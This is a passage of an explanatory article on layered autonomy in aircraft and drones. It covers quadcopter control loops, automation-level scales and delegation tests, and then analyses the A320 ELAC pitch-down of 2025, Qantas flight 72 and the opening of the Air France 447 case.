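# Layered autonomy in aircraft and drones: which functions can run without human awareness and which should stay with the pilot

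## How the control of an aircraft divides into layers

Engineers usually divide the control of an aircraft into layers. The lowest layer works hundreds of times a second to steady the aircraft's rotation and attitude (nose up or down, banked left or right, and the direction it points). The layers above it hold a speed or position, follow a route, keep clear of terrain and other traffic, and land. At the top, a person or software decides where the flight is going and what it is for. Each layer sets targets for the one below it.

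Machines have long handled the lowest layer of control. According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), engineers first used the word "autonomy" for the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulated steam engines. On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's inputs go to computers that move the control surfaces, so the pilot no longer controls the lowest layer directly. On many drones, software also flies the route.

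It is an open question how far up the layers of control automation should extend and how much the pilot must know about what it does there. Authority is the power to decide or move something, and awareness is what the pilot knows about a function. The two are separate, since a pilot can have full authority over a function without knowing what it is currently doing, or can watch everything a function does but be unable to switch it off.

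### A quadcopter in wind

Suppose a 1.5 kg quadcopter, a drone with four upward-facing rotors, has to hover over one spot in a steady wind. The wind pushes on it with 3 newtons (N), roughly the force of a fresh breeze on a drone that size. The rotors push only toward the top of the airframe, so the drone has to lean before it can push sideways.

Two balances fix the amount of lean. The vertical part of the thrust has to carry the weight, 1.5 × 9.81 = 14.7 N. The horizontal part has to cancel the 3 N of drag. With thrust T and tilt angle θ:

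T cos θ = 14.7 N and T sin θ = 3 N

Hence tan θ = 3/14.7 = 0.204, so θ is about 11.5 degrees, and T = √(14.7² + 3²), or about 15 N. Holding position in this wind takes 2 per cent more thrust than hovering in still air, and a lean visible from the ground. Nobody commands that lean, because the operator has let go of the sticks and the only target anyone has set is a point in space.

The route from the point to the lean appears in PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source autopilot. Suppose the wind has just got up. It has carried the drone 0.4 m off its point, and the drone is still drifting at 0.3 m/s. With round numbers in place of PX4's own tuning values, the chain runs like this:

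1. The position controller multiplies the distance by a fixed gain. With a gain of 1, the target velocity is 0.4 m/s back upwind.
2. The velocity controller compares that target with the actual drift. The gap is 0.7 m/s, and a gain of 2 turns it into a target acceleration of 1.4 m/s².
3. A conversion step turns the acceleration into a tilt: arctan(1.4/9.81), or about 8 degrees.
4. The attitude controller compares 8 degrees with the present attitude, which is level, and with a gain of 6 sets a target rotation rate of just under 50 degrees per second.
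5. The rate controller compares that target with the gyroscope readings and works out how hard to twist the airframe.
6. The mixer, software that holds a model of where the motors sit, splits thrust and twist into four motor commands. The downwind rotors speed up, the upwind rotors slow down, and the drone leans into the wind.

A few seconds later the drone is back on its point but still leans 11.5 degrees. The position error is zero, so the target velocity is zero, and the velocity error is zero as well. The lean now comes from the sum of past errors, which PX4's velocity controller uses along with the present error and its rate of change. That sum grew while the drone was drifting and settled at the value that cancels the wind, 2 m/s² (3 N on 1.5 kg). No person entered this value, and it is the velocity controller's only record of the wind.

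| Layer | Target it takes | Target it hands down | Value in the steady 3 N wind | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A point | Velocity | 0 m/s | 100 |
| Velocity | Velocity | Acceleration, converted to tilt and thrust | 2 m/s² upwind, so 11.5° and 15 N | 100 |
| Attitude | Tilt | Rotation rate | 0° per second | 200 |
| Rotation rate | Rotation rate | Twist, which the mixer shares among the motors | About 3.75 N from each rotor | 800 |

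The update rates in the table come from one user's check of one flight-control board, reported in the PX4 forum thread *Changing the Frequency of the Position Controller to 100Hz*. The user suspected that the rates in the official diagram were wrong. The fastest rate matches the rate loop's default in *Overview of multicopter control from sensors to motors*, by two PX4 maintainers, Grob and Bresciani (2020). Users could set that loop to anywhere from 400 to 4,000 updates a second. The navigator, which supplies the waypoints, runs "considerably slower", according to PX4's architectural overview.

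Nested layers can all run at the same update rate. ArduPilot, the other big open-source autopilot, runs the whole chain from flight mode to motor command on every update, 400 times a second on the common Pixhawk board, according to its *Copter Attitude Control*. ArduPilot's *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning* describes an optional setting that runs the innermost loop separately and faster, for instance at 1,000 updates a second. A layer's task and how quickly its target changes identify it better than its update rate does.

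When the motors can't produce all the thrust requested, PX4 works out the vertical thrust first and gives the horizontal push whatever remains, √(T_max² − T_vertical²). If the drone in the example can produce 20 N at most, about 13.5 N remains for resisting the wind, provided the separate tilt limit allows it. In a stronger wind, the drone keeps its height and drifts away. That is probably the right priority over open ground, but it is still a choice between two things the operator wanted, and a programmer made it long before the flight.

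### Wind angles and the heading correction

An aeroplane's wings make lift only while air flows over them from the front, so the aeroplane cannot lean into the wind from any side as a quadcopter can. The direction of the oncoming air therefore matters as much as the aeroplane's attitude. Two wind angles describe that direction. The angle of attack is the vertical angle at which the air meets the wing, and sideslip is the corresponding horizontal angle.

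Attitude describes the aircraft's orientation relative to the horizon, which can differ widely from its orientation relative to the oncoming air, described by the wind angles. For example, if an aeroplane with its nose exactly level moves forward at 70 m/s and sinks at 12 m/s through still air, the air meets it from about 10 degrees below the nose. Beyond a critical angle of attack, around 15 degrees for many wings, the flow separates from the upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. This is called a stall, and it can happen with the nose above, on or below the horizon.

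Sideslip is a milder nuisance in ordinary flight, where it adds drag and pushes everything in the cabin to one side. When the operator commands a turn, the autopilot keeps sideslip small by adding the yaw (nose-left or nose-right rotation) that the bank requires. In PX4, the target yaw rate is (g/V) sin φ cos θ, where V is the airspeed, φ the bank angle and θ here the pitch angle. For a small fixed-wing drone banked 30 degrees at 20 m/s with its nose level, that is about 14 degrees per second.

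A steady crosswind carries an aircraft off its track over the ground. People often confuse this with sideslip, but an aircraft in free flight moves along with the air around it, so the wind does not blow on its side. To hold its track with zero sideslip, the aircraft has to point upwind by an angle whose sine is the crosswind divided by the airspeed. At an airspeed of 20 m/s in a 5 m/s crosswind, the correction is 14.5 degrees and speed along the track falls to 19.4 m/s. Either the pilot or a guidance function works out this heading. On an approach to land, the pilot sees the runway off to one side of the windscreen, and the aircraft has to swing into line just before the wheels touch.

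### Guidance, collision avoidance, landing and mission

The guidance layer turns a route into headings, heights and speeds. Height and speed are hard to control separately in an aeroplane because pitch and throttle each affect both. Raising the nose gains height but loses speed, while opening the throttle increases speed and, with it, height. The PX4 autopilot handles this by using the throttle to control the total of height energy and speed energy, and the pitch angle to control how the aircraft trades one for the other.

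In that scheme, the software holds the height and lets the speed settle below the target if the throttle reaches its limit while the aircraft is flying between its normal cruising speed and a faster target. Poor control of speed and height often comes from poor control of pitch, one layer down. A fault can therefore show up on a different layer from the one where it started, and a pilot who looks only at the symptom may adjust the wrong thing.

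The upper layers work more slowly because their problems take more computing, as Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) explain in general terms in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*. The bottom layer has to correct disturbances before they grow, so it can use only simple formulas that a computer evaluates at once. Planning a path means searching over a long stretch of the future, so it happens less often. Sorting out goals and their order takes even more computing. While the slow layers are computing, the fast ones respond to anything unexpected.

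Matni and his co-authors start from the problem of finding a rule that turns the machine's state into control inputs at every instant, so that the machine achieves its goals, obeys physics and stays within its safe limits. This problem is usually intractable when solved whole, so they describe the motion in three ways, as a coarse plan, a smooth reference path and the actual movement. Strictly, the three versions should agree at every moment. The method relaxes that requirement and lets each layer work on its own version, on the assumption that the layer below will follow it closely.

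This leaves an error between the planned path and the actual movement, which the planner has to allow for. In the paper's example, a small robot must stay inside a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The feedback layer can hold it within 0.05 of its path, so the planner has to keep the path between −0.95 and 0.95. If the error exceeds 0.05, the plan is no longer safe, even though it hasn't changed. A higher layer therefore depends on limits it may be unable to check, and so does a pilot who sits above a layer of software. This makes one of the gaps that Matni and colleagues admit rather important, namely that they have no quantitative tools for deciding how many layers there should be or what information should pass between them.

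The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics white paper *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) compares the layers to army ranks. Feedback control is like a private, who follows orders and decides very little. Guidance and planning are like a lieutenant, who turns a few orders into paths for the platoon and reports back on whether they are feasible. Mission-level decision making is like a general, who picks goals and constraints within bounds set by a higher authority. According to the white paper, most people would call the private's work "automated" rather than "autonomous".

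The institute acknowledges that, despite efforts at a standard, a common understanding of how to define the layers and where exactly an autonomous decision happens "remains elusive". Its own alternative list has five layers: objective, mission, system, vehicle and component.

Collision avoidance, for example, does not belong to a fixed layer. An alerting system such as TCAS watches nearby traffic and recommends a climb or a descent, but the pilot flies the manoeuvre. A system that detects an imminent collision, steers away and then returns control is a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides whoever or whatever is flying when the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit. Such a monitor bypasses guidance and takes over the lower layers for a few seconds. Landing also spans several layers. Choosing a runway is a mission decision, flying the approach path is guidance,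 and controlling the last few metres before touchdown relies on fast feedback. An automatic landing system has to do all three in the right order.

At the mission layer, most commercial drones carry software that executes an uploaded plan, and some also have a function that handles contingencies such as an engine failure or a lost radio link. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a cargo drone flying between two regional airports when a motorway accident brings rescue helicopters into its path and bad weather builds ahead. A simple contingency function can send the drone home or to an alternate airport, but weighing the remaining fuel, the importance of the cargo and the available landing sites against one another is harder. The paper builds on an earlier architecture in which the pilot decides on changes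 to the flight plan and the mission's objectives.

Authority over a layer can also shift during a flight, as it routinely does by radio in crewed aviation. *Design Considerations for a Variable Autonomy Executive for UAS in the NAS*, a NASA-led paper by Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues on drones in US airspace, points out that a controller may dictate every heading, in which case the pilot behaves much like a remote-controlled drone. A few minutes later, the same controller may tell the pilot to resume navigation, or to turn towards the runway "at your discretion". The layer at which the pilot decides has then changed, even though the pilot and the aircraft are the same.

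### Rating how much the machine does

Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to measure the share of work that a machine takes over. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

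The top of that scale mixes the machine's authority with the person's awareness. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the machine acts without asking, and only the person's awareness decreases from one level to the next. For a designer who wants a machine that acts by itself and keeps the pilot well informed, the scale offers level 7, where the machine reports after it acts, but it doesn't cover displays that show the function at work or how near it is to its limits.

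A single number also doesn't show which part of a task the machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. TCAS would score high on the first two stages, about 4 on the choice, because it offers one manoeuvre, and 1 on the execution, because the pilot flies it. On the old scale TCAS is a 4, which doesn't show that the pilot depends on its sensing and analysis. The quadcopter's position hold would score near the top on all four stages.

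The 2000 model also changed the standard for judging a design. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes the work left to people as well as taking some of it away. They would have designers look first at the effects on the person, including mental workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

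The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, wanted to drop level scales altogether. It had reviewed a number of studies that the department had funded and found them "counter-productive". One complaint was that a machine can be at several levels at once. For example, a drone may hold its position without help while its operator chooses every waypoint by hand. The right division of control between operator and machine also changes between take-off, cruise and landing, so a single label for the whole vehicle and mission describes very little.

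The Board also objected to how program managers used the scales. Sheridan had meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, but managers treated the higher levels as goals. That drew money and attention to the computer and away from the displays and controls that let an operator tell whether the machine was doing what the mission required. The Board blamed this habit for brittle designs that needed extra staff to work around their gaps. It proposed replacing the levels with an account of what the person and the computer each do for every function and phase of a mission, and what the larger system loses by that division.

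The objection applies fully to ratings of whole vehicles. It applies less to the four-stage model, which rates functions and allows a different level at each stage, though a fixed rating still misses changes during a flight. Scales are still used despite the objection, and they are convenient for regulators, who need categories to attach rules to. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) lists separate six-level schemes for spacecraft and for cars, and Europe's aviation regulator has its own levels for artificial intelligence.

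### Three ways of not knowing

None of these scales adequately covers what the pilot does not know. "The pilot was unaware of it" can describe at least three situations, some much more worrying than others.

The mildest case is routine work that the operator doesn't notice. The quadcopter's operator pays no attention to thousands of small motor corrections and would fly worse by trying to follow them. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) gives a similar example from the human body, the reflex that steadies blood pressure. It runs without conscious attention, but higher levels can still adjust it, as they do during exercise, when the body lets blood pressure stay up. An operator in this case knows the function exists and could check what it is doing, but has no reason to.

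A function can also activate without any notice to the operator. For example, the wind may rise until the quadcopter reaches its thrust limit and the rule that favours height over position takes effect. If no message appears, the operator sees the drone sliding sideways and has to guess whether the cause is the wind, a bad satellite fix or a failing motor. Having read about the rule in the manual is of limited help, because the operator doesn't know that it is active.

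The most serious kind is not knowing that the function exists. An operator who has never heard of the height rule cannot recognise its effects or look it up under pressure, and may work against it. A warning light would not help much, since the operator would not know what it meant. Only training and documentation before the flight can fix this.

The usual advice on awareness does not cover this last case. AIAA's white paper lists three things a person should know about an autonomous teammate: what it is doing, why it did something, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. All three assume the person knows the teammate is there. They are also more than anyone needs to know about a rate controller. Explaining each of 800 corrections a second would overwhelm the operator, but one line of text when the thrust limit takes effect could save the aircraft.

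### Five candidate tests for delegation

If levels are a poor guide to which functions a machine should have, five tests could be used instead. Each is a question about a single function at a particular phase of flight.

1. *How much time is there?* At 800 updates a second, the rate controller has 1.25 milliseconds for each correction, and a person needs a couple of hundred milliseconds merely to react to a signal. At the other end, controllers near busy airports told Lowry and colleagues in an informal survey that they expect pilots to answer within three seconds, which people manage. Lack of time is a strong reason to delegate. Plenty of time is only a weak reason to refuse.

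2. *Can designers specify the right action in advance?* For the tilt of a quadcopter they can, in one line of trigonometry. For a known fault they can often write down a fixed response. AIAA notes that today's aircraft still rely largely on people for complex failures and for events that no designer foresaw.

3. *Who has the better information?* Gyroscopes measure rotation better than any pilot feels it. A pilot may see smoke, or a blocked runway, that no sensor on board can recognise. For drones the balance can tip during the flight, since a remote operator with a weak radio link may have an old or incomplete picture of what is happening around the aircraft.

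4. *Can anyone undo the action?* The next update corrects a wrong tilt. A diversion to another airport costs time and fuel, but the crew can usually reverse it for a while. Nobody can take back a forced landing or the release of a weapon.

5. *Does the action involve a choice of goals?* Holding a heading does not. Deciding whether to press on with a damaged aircraft does, because it sets the cargo against the machine, and perhaps both against people on the ground.

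The tests can conflict. In the offshore wind farm plan that Nagarajan and colleagues discuss, a delivery drone in trouble can fly home or, as a last resort, deliberately crash into the sea to avoid endangering workers and turbines. There may be only seconds to act and no reliable link to the operator, which is a reason to let the machine decide. But a crash is irreversible and sacrifices the aircraft to protect people and other equipment, which is a reason to leave the decision to a person. The designers avoided this conflict by ranking the goals beforehand, which was possible because the water around a wind farm is a tolerable place to crash. A relief drone over a flooded district has no known safe place to come down, and the next supply run may depend on that drone.

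## The A320 pitch-down of October 2025: stabilising functions the pilot never sees

Steadying an airliner is fast, predictable work, so it passes most of the tests for delegation. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner to give this work to digital computers, and its crews normally pay no attention to them. On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped in smooth air without any command from the pilots. The drop injured 22 people, and one of those computers was the suspected cause.

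### From sidestick to elevator

An A320 pilot steers with a sidestick, a short handle beside the seat. Computers, rather than cables or rods, link it to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. In normal flight, moving the stick forward or back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 g in level flight and higher in a pull-up. Moving it sideways commands a roll rate of up to 15 degrees per second. The computers compare the command with the measured motion and move the control surfaces to correct any difference.

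Suppose a pilot cruising at 230 m/s pulls the stick back far enough to command 1.2 g. The extra 0.2 g bends the flight path upward at 0.2g/V, or about half a degree per second. After four seconds the path is two degrees steeper. When the pilot lets go, the computers return to holding 1 g and the aircraft stays on its new path. The pilot never has to choose the elevator angle, which depends on speed, weight and balance. The computers also trim the aircraft by slowly turning the whole tailplane so that the elevators need not stay deflected. On older aircraft the pilot does that by hand.

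Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs) share control of pitch and roll, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). ELAC 2 normally drives the elevators. If it fails, ELAC 1 takes over, and SECs back up both. This is closer to a sequence of backups than to the vote Astronomy compares it to. Inside each computer, one channel calculates the commands and another checks them, and the computer disengages when the two disagree.

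Airbus calls the rule that turns stick movements into control-surface movements a "control law". The A320 has three ranked control laws, and failures move it to a lower one.

| Law | Stick in pitch asks for | Stick in roll asks for | Trim | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Roll rate | Automatic | Load factor, pitch, bank, angle of attack, high speed |
| Alternate | Load factor | Surface position | Automatic | Load factor; otherwise warnings and weaker corrections that the pilot can override |
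| Direct | Surface position | Surface position | By hand | None, only warnings |

In alternate law the aircraft responds to the stick in pitch much as before, but the pilot can now stall it, as the crew of Air France 447 did in 2009. Lowering the landing gear in alternate law switches the aircraft to direct law. If all five computers fail, the pilot can still tilt the tailplane with a mechanical trim wheel and steer with the rudder, which is meant to keep the aircraft flying while the crew restarts a system.

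Airbus has been trying to reduce how much protection is lost when a failure degrades the flight controls. The company's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a software upgrade that limits nose-up pitch in alternate law while the flaps and gear are up, so that a pilot who keeps pulling loses speed less quickly. Another upgrade keeps the normal protections running after yaw damping fails, though they may be less effective.

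### How angle-of-attack protection works

In normal law, the computers will not allow more than 2.5 g with the flaps up, however hard the pilot pulls. They also limit bank to 67 degrees, roughly the angle at which a level turn needs 2.5 g, and reduce it to 33 degrees if the pilot releases the stick.

Stall protection instead changes what the stick controls. Below a threshold angle of attack that Airbus calls alpha-prot, the stick commands load factor as usual. Above it, the stick's position commands an angle of attack, and nose-up trimming stops. The aircraft holds alpha-prot if the pilot releases the stick, and goes to alpha-max, slightly below the angle at which the wing stalls, if the pilot holds it fully back. At alpha-floor, a point between the two, the automatic throttle applies full power wherever the pilot has left the levers. A frightened pilot can therefore hold the stick fully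 back and get nearly all the lift the wing can make without stalling it.

The arrangement depends entirely on the angle-of-attack reading. If a false reading is high enough, the computers lower the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and the pilot may not be able to stop them by pulling back on the sidestick.

### Limits a pilot can and cannot push through

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, also have envelope protection, but it makes exceeding the limits harder, whereas Airbus's prevents it. As a 777 slows towards the stall, the control column gets heavier and the pilot can no longer use trim to relieve the force. If the bank passes 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle. A pilot who pulls or turns hard enough can exceed either limit.

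The case for Airbus's approach is clearest when the ground is close. A crew that suddenly finds a hillside ahead needs maximum climb at once. On an unprotected aircraft, a pilot who pulls too hard stalls, and many pilots would pull too gently for fear of that. With a firm limit, they can pull all the way back immediately, and the computers keep the aircraft just short of a stall.

Boeing argues that designers cannot foresee everything, so the person on board should have the last word. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s needs roughly 360 m to level out at 2.5 g. Certification rules require the structure to withstand one and a half times that load, 3.75 g, without collapsing, and at 3.75 g the aircraft would need only about 200 m. Airbus's 2.5 g limit prevents the pilot from pulling out in that shorter distance, even though bending the airframe would be far better than hitting the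 ground. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell some 30,000 feet off California, and its crew pulled out at around 5 g with serious damage to the tail. They might not have had room at 2.5 g, but a protected aircraft would have been much harder to roll into that dive.

A more troubling objection to firm limits is that they can act on bad data. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack probes on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position as it climbed out of Bilbao. Because the two frozen probes agreed, the computers rejected the good one. The angle-of-attack protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet while the pilots pulled back on the stick. They had to keep holding the stick back to stay level until they switched off an air data unit, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. Reports of blocked probes led US regulators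 to require new software in every ELAC across the A320 family, under a rule on the US Department of Transportation website.

Airbus credits envelope protection with a 90 per cent cut in loss-of-control accidents between the third generation of jets and the fourth. This is a strong argument for having limits, though newer aircraft are better in other ways too. It does little to settle the dispute with Boeing, because Airbus's accident statistics also put the 777 and 787 in the fourth generation. Firm limits seem the better choice against ordinary human error, provided the crew can remove them quickly when the data behind them are wrong, more quickly than the Lufthansa crew could.

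### Five seconds on flight 1230

JetBlue flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people aboard when its nose pitched down and it lost about 100 feet. It had been cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf in clear weather. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, as reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive.

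The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened during the switch from one ELAC to the other, according to the French investigator BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's fault report, which lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2. Mechanics replaced that computer after the flight recorder data pointed to it.

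The airline and both aviation regulators agree that the autopilot stayed engaged throughout, although some news accounts said the pilots regained control. An A320's autopilot sends targets to the flight control computers, which move the elevators. Once a working computer controlled the elevators again, the autopilot's routine correction was probably enough to recover the aircraft. The guidance layer corrected an error in the layer beneath it before a pilot could have done much.

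Losing only 100 feet can still hurt people, because height is a poor measure of how violent an upset is. People without belts leave their seats when the aircraft accelerates downward faster than free fall, and half a second of free fall covers only 1.2 m.

On 28 November Airbus alerted airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), blaming a weakness in one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, when running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move on their own and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, a change Airbus expected to take three hours of labour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the change compulsory the same day and allowed each aircraft at most three flights, without passengers, to reach a workshop.

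About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the jets could be fixed quickly by going back to the old software, while Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft. About 550 of them might need the work, at a labour cost of $255 each.

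The software that airlines removed, L104, was part of a safety improvement. Airbus's alert lists it as supporting the first step of "Safety Beyond Standard", an Airbus programme to bring older models closer to the A350's defences against loss of control. The alternate-law upgrades described earlier belong to the same programme. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* makes the same connection in its headline. Airbus has not said publicly which new function in L104, if any, was at fault.

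### The Sun, a cosmic ray and the software

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight control data, and it mentioned solar flares in its alert to airlines. A fast particle passing through a chip can corrupt data by flipping a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. Airliners at cruising height are exposed to far more of these particles than computers on the ground.

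Space-weather scientists soon pointed out that the Sun had been quiet. University of Surrey researchers said in a press release of 29 November, quoted in Astronomy, that the JetBlue aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude. In *Struck by a cosmic ray*, on Space.com, their colleague Clive Dyer suggested a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system, as the cause. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar research centre, SIDC, reaches the same conclusion because no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October.

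Nobody has published a trace of the flipped bit. According to SIDC, Airbus tested various explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all except radiation. This is reasonable evidence that radiation was the cause, but it depends on the list of explanations being complete.

If a cosmic ray rather than a solar flare triggered the fault, the flaw was more worrying, because cosmic rays arrive all the time. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors an hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a strong solar storm on 11 November, when radiation at flight altitude rose to nearly ten times its usual level. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of unprotected memory would have one error every 17 hours. In normal conditions it would have about one every 170 hours, if errors fall in proportion to radiation. Six thousand such computers, each flying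 ten hours a day, would then have some 350 flipped bits a day. The memory size is an assumption, but even if it is far off, flight control software has to treat flipped bits as routine.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how designers protect aircraft computers from particles that corrupt data. Daniels, who helped write the main software standard for airborne systems, worked on the landing gear computers of the A380. Their main defence, as elsewhere in aviation, was several redundant channels. The programmers also kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two.

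Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that no other channel cross-checked and that lacked this kind of protection in software. That would explain why going back to an older program helped, even though no program can stop a particle from hitting a chip. It is also unclear who was responsible for the program. According to a post in the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software that ran the function in question.

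In 2026, investigators and regulators were more cautious than Airbus had been in its first announcement. The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 29 January, names no cause and records only that Airbus's preliminary assessment found a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. Investigators had the two computers examined at a Thales plant in France, and Germany's accident investigators later joined the inquiry with the sensor maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as their adviser. On 8 July, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and allows other ELAC versions that Airbus approves. The directive also describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor, and it does not contain the word "radiation".

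### Qantas flight 72

An earlier Airbus upset has a much fuller explanation. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which measure airspeed, angle of attack and attitude, began producing false values in short spikes. The autopilot disconnected and warnings appeared, most of them spurious. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

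The computers checked the three angle-of-attack values they received and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed sharply from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds before returning to live readings. This handled a single spike well, but a second spike could arrive 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers returned to live readings.

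Suppose the true angle was 2 degrees and the faulty unit reported 50. During the first spike, the computers would keep using the remembered 2 degrees. If the unit reported 50 again as the hold expired, the average would jump to 26 degrees, well beyond the stall angle. The computers would then respond to a nonexistent stall by lowering the nose.

The unit's processor probably produced the false values by labelling one measurement as another, so that an altitude, for instance, could arrive marked as angle of attack. The ATSB could not determine what triggered this. It found too little evidence to decide whether a particle strike was responsible, though Dyer, who advised the investigation, thinks a strike is likely.

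Airbus redesigned the angle-of-attack checks on the A330 and A340. It also reviewed the corresponding checks on the A320 and A380, according to an ATSB safety-action record. That review dealt with bad data entering the flight control computers, but the suspected corruption on JetBlue 1230 was inside one of the computers.

### When a pilot can safely not know

Aviation rules allow these computers to work without the crew following what they are doing, provided dangerous failures are extremely rare. The permitted rate depends on the consequences. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which causes serious injuries to a few people, should occur less than once in ten million.

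The ATSB classed the Qantas upset as hazardous because a worse outcome was very unlikely. It was the only such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate within the limit for hazardous events. Had investigators judged it potentially catastrophic, the same rate would have been about 36 times the limit, though a rate based on one event is very uncertain. JetBlue's upset hurt fewer people, but regulators took the underlying fault more seriously. The FAA warned that it could leave an aircraft unable to fly and land safely. Even if all 6,000 aircraft flew ten hours a day, they would log only about 22 million hours a year, so a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would be expected about once in 46 years.

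Redundancy makes such low rates possible, but only while the backups work. Suppose each of two computers fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that both fail on the same two-hour flight is one in 25 million. If one has already failed before take-off, the chance of losing the other is one in 5,000. Airbus (2022) describes an A320 that kept flying with a recurring pitch fault in ELAC 1. Mechanics could not reproduce the fault on the ground, so they reset the computer and sent the aircraft back out each time. Several flights later, ELAC 2 also had a pitch fault, and the aircraft dropped into alternate law. The crew landed safely. Pilots can safely ignore the inner loop only if someone on the ground tracks its faults.

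A software mistake is harder to guard against because every copy has it. Airbus's instructions for removing L104 cover both ELACs on each aircraft, so the second was not an independent check on the first in this respect. The SECs help because their hardware and software are different. A failure rate also means little for an undiscovered design error, so certification looks at how developers specify, review and test the program. This usually works, but on the A330 and A340 the peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations and tests of the early 1990s all missed the 1.2-second flaw.

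When the computers fail, the crew's options depend mostly on how much time they have. In a slow failure, a message identifies the faulty computer, and the crew can switch it off from the overhead panel, fly in alternate or direct law, and land with more work than usual. Pilots train for these laws and know that the ELACs exist, whereas the first 737 MAX crews did not know about the trim function MCAS. After the Qantas accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for the faulty data unit, and when another Qantas A330 had the same failure that December, no upset followed.

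Pilots have almost no time to react to a sudden failure. The command that caused most of the passenger injuries on Qantas flight 72 lasted less than two seconds. By the time a pilot has felt the drop, decided that it is not turbulence and pulled back, anyone without a seat belt has already hit the ceiling. At least 60 of the passengers on that flight were seated with their belts undone.

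## Air France 447: automation that compensates silently and then hands back control

The JetBlue upset ended quickly because the autopilot stayed engaged and corrected it. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disconnected over the Atlantic at night, and two copilots had to fly by hand. The engines, wings and controls all worked. The aircraft stalled within about a minute and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight using recorders that salvage crews raised from the seabed nearly two years later.

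### Ice in the speed probes

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. The pressure inside the tube, minus the pressure of the surrounding air, gives the airspeed. The A330 has three heated probes. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, and they block it. The pressure inside then falls, and so does the calculated airspeed. These blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

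A false airspeed also corrupts other readings, because the computers use speed to correct them. In BEA's example, an A330 is flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind. If a blockage cuts the measured Mach number to 0.3, the indicated airspeed drops from 272 to 97 knots, the displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet, and the computed wind becomes a 249-knot tailwind.

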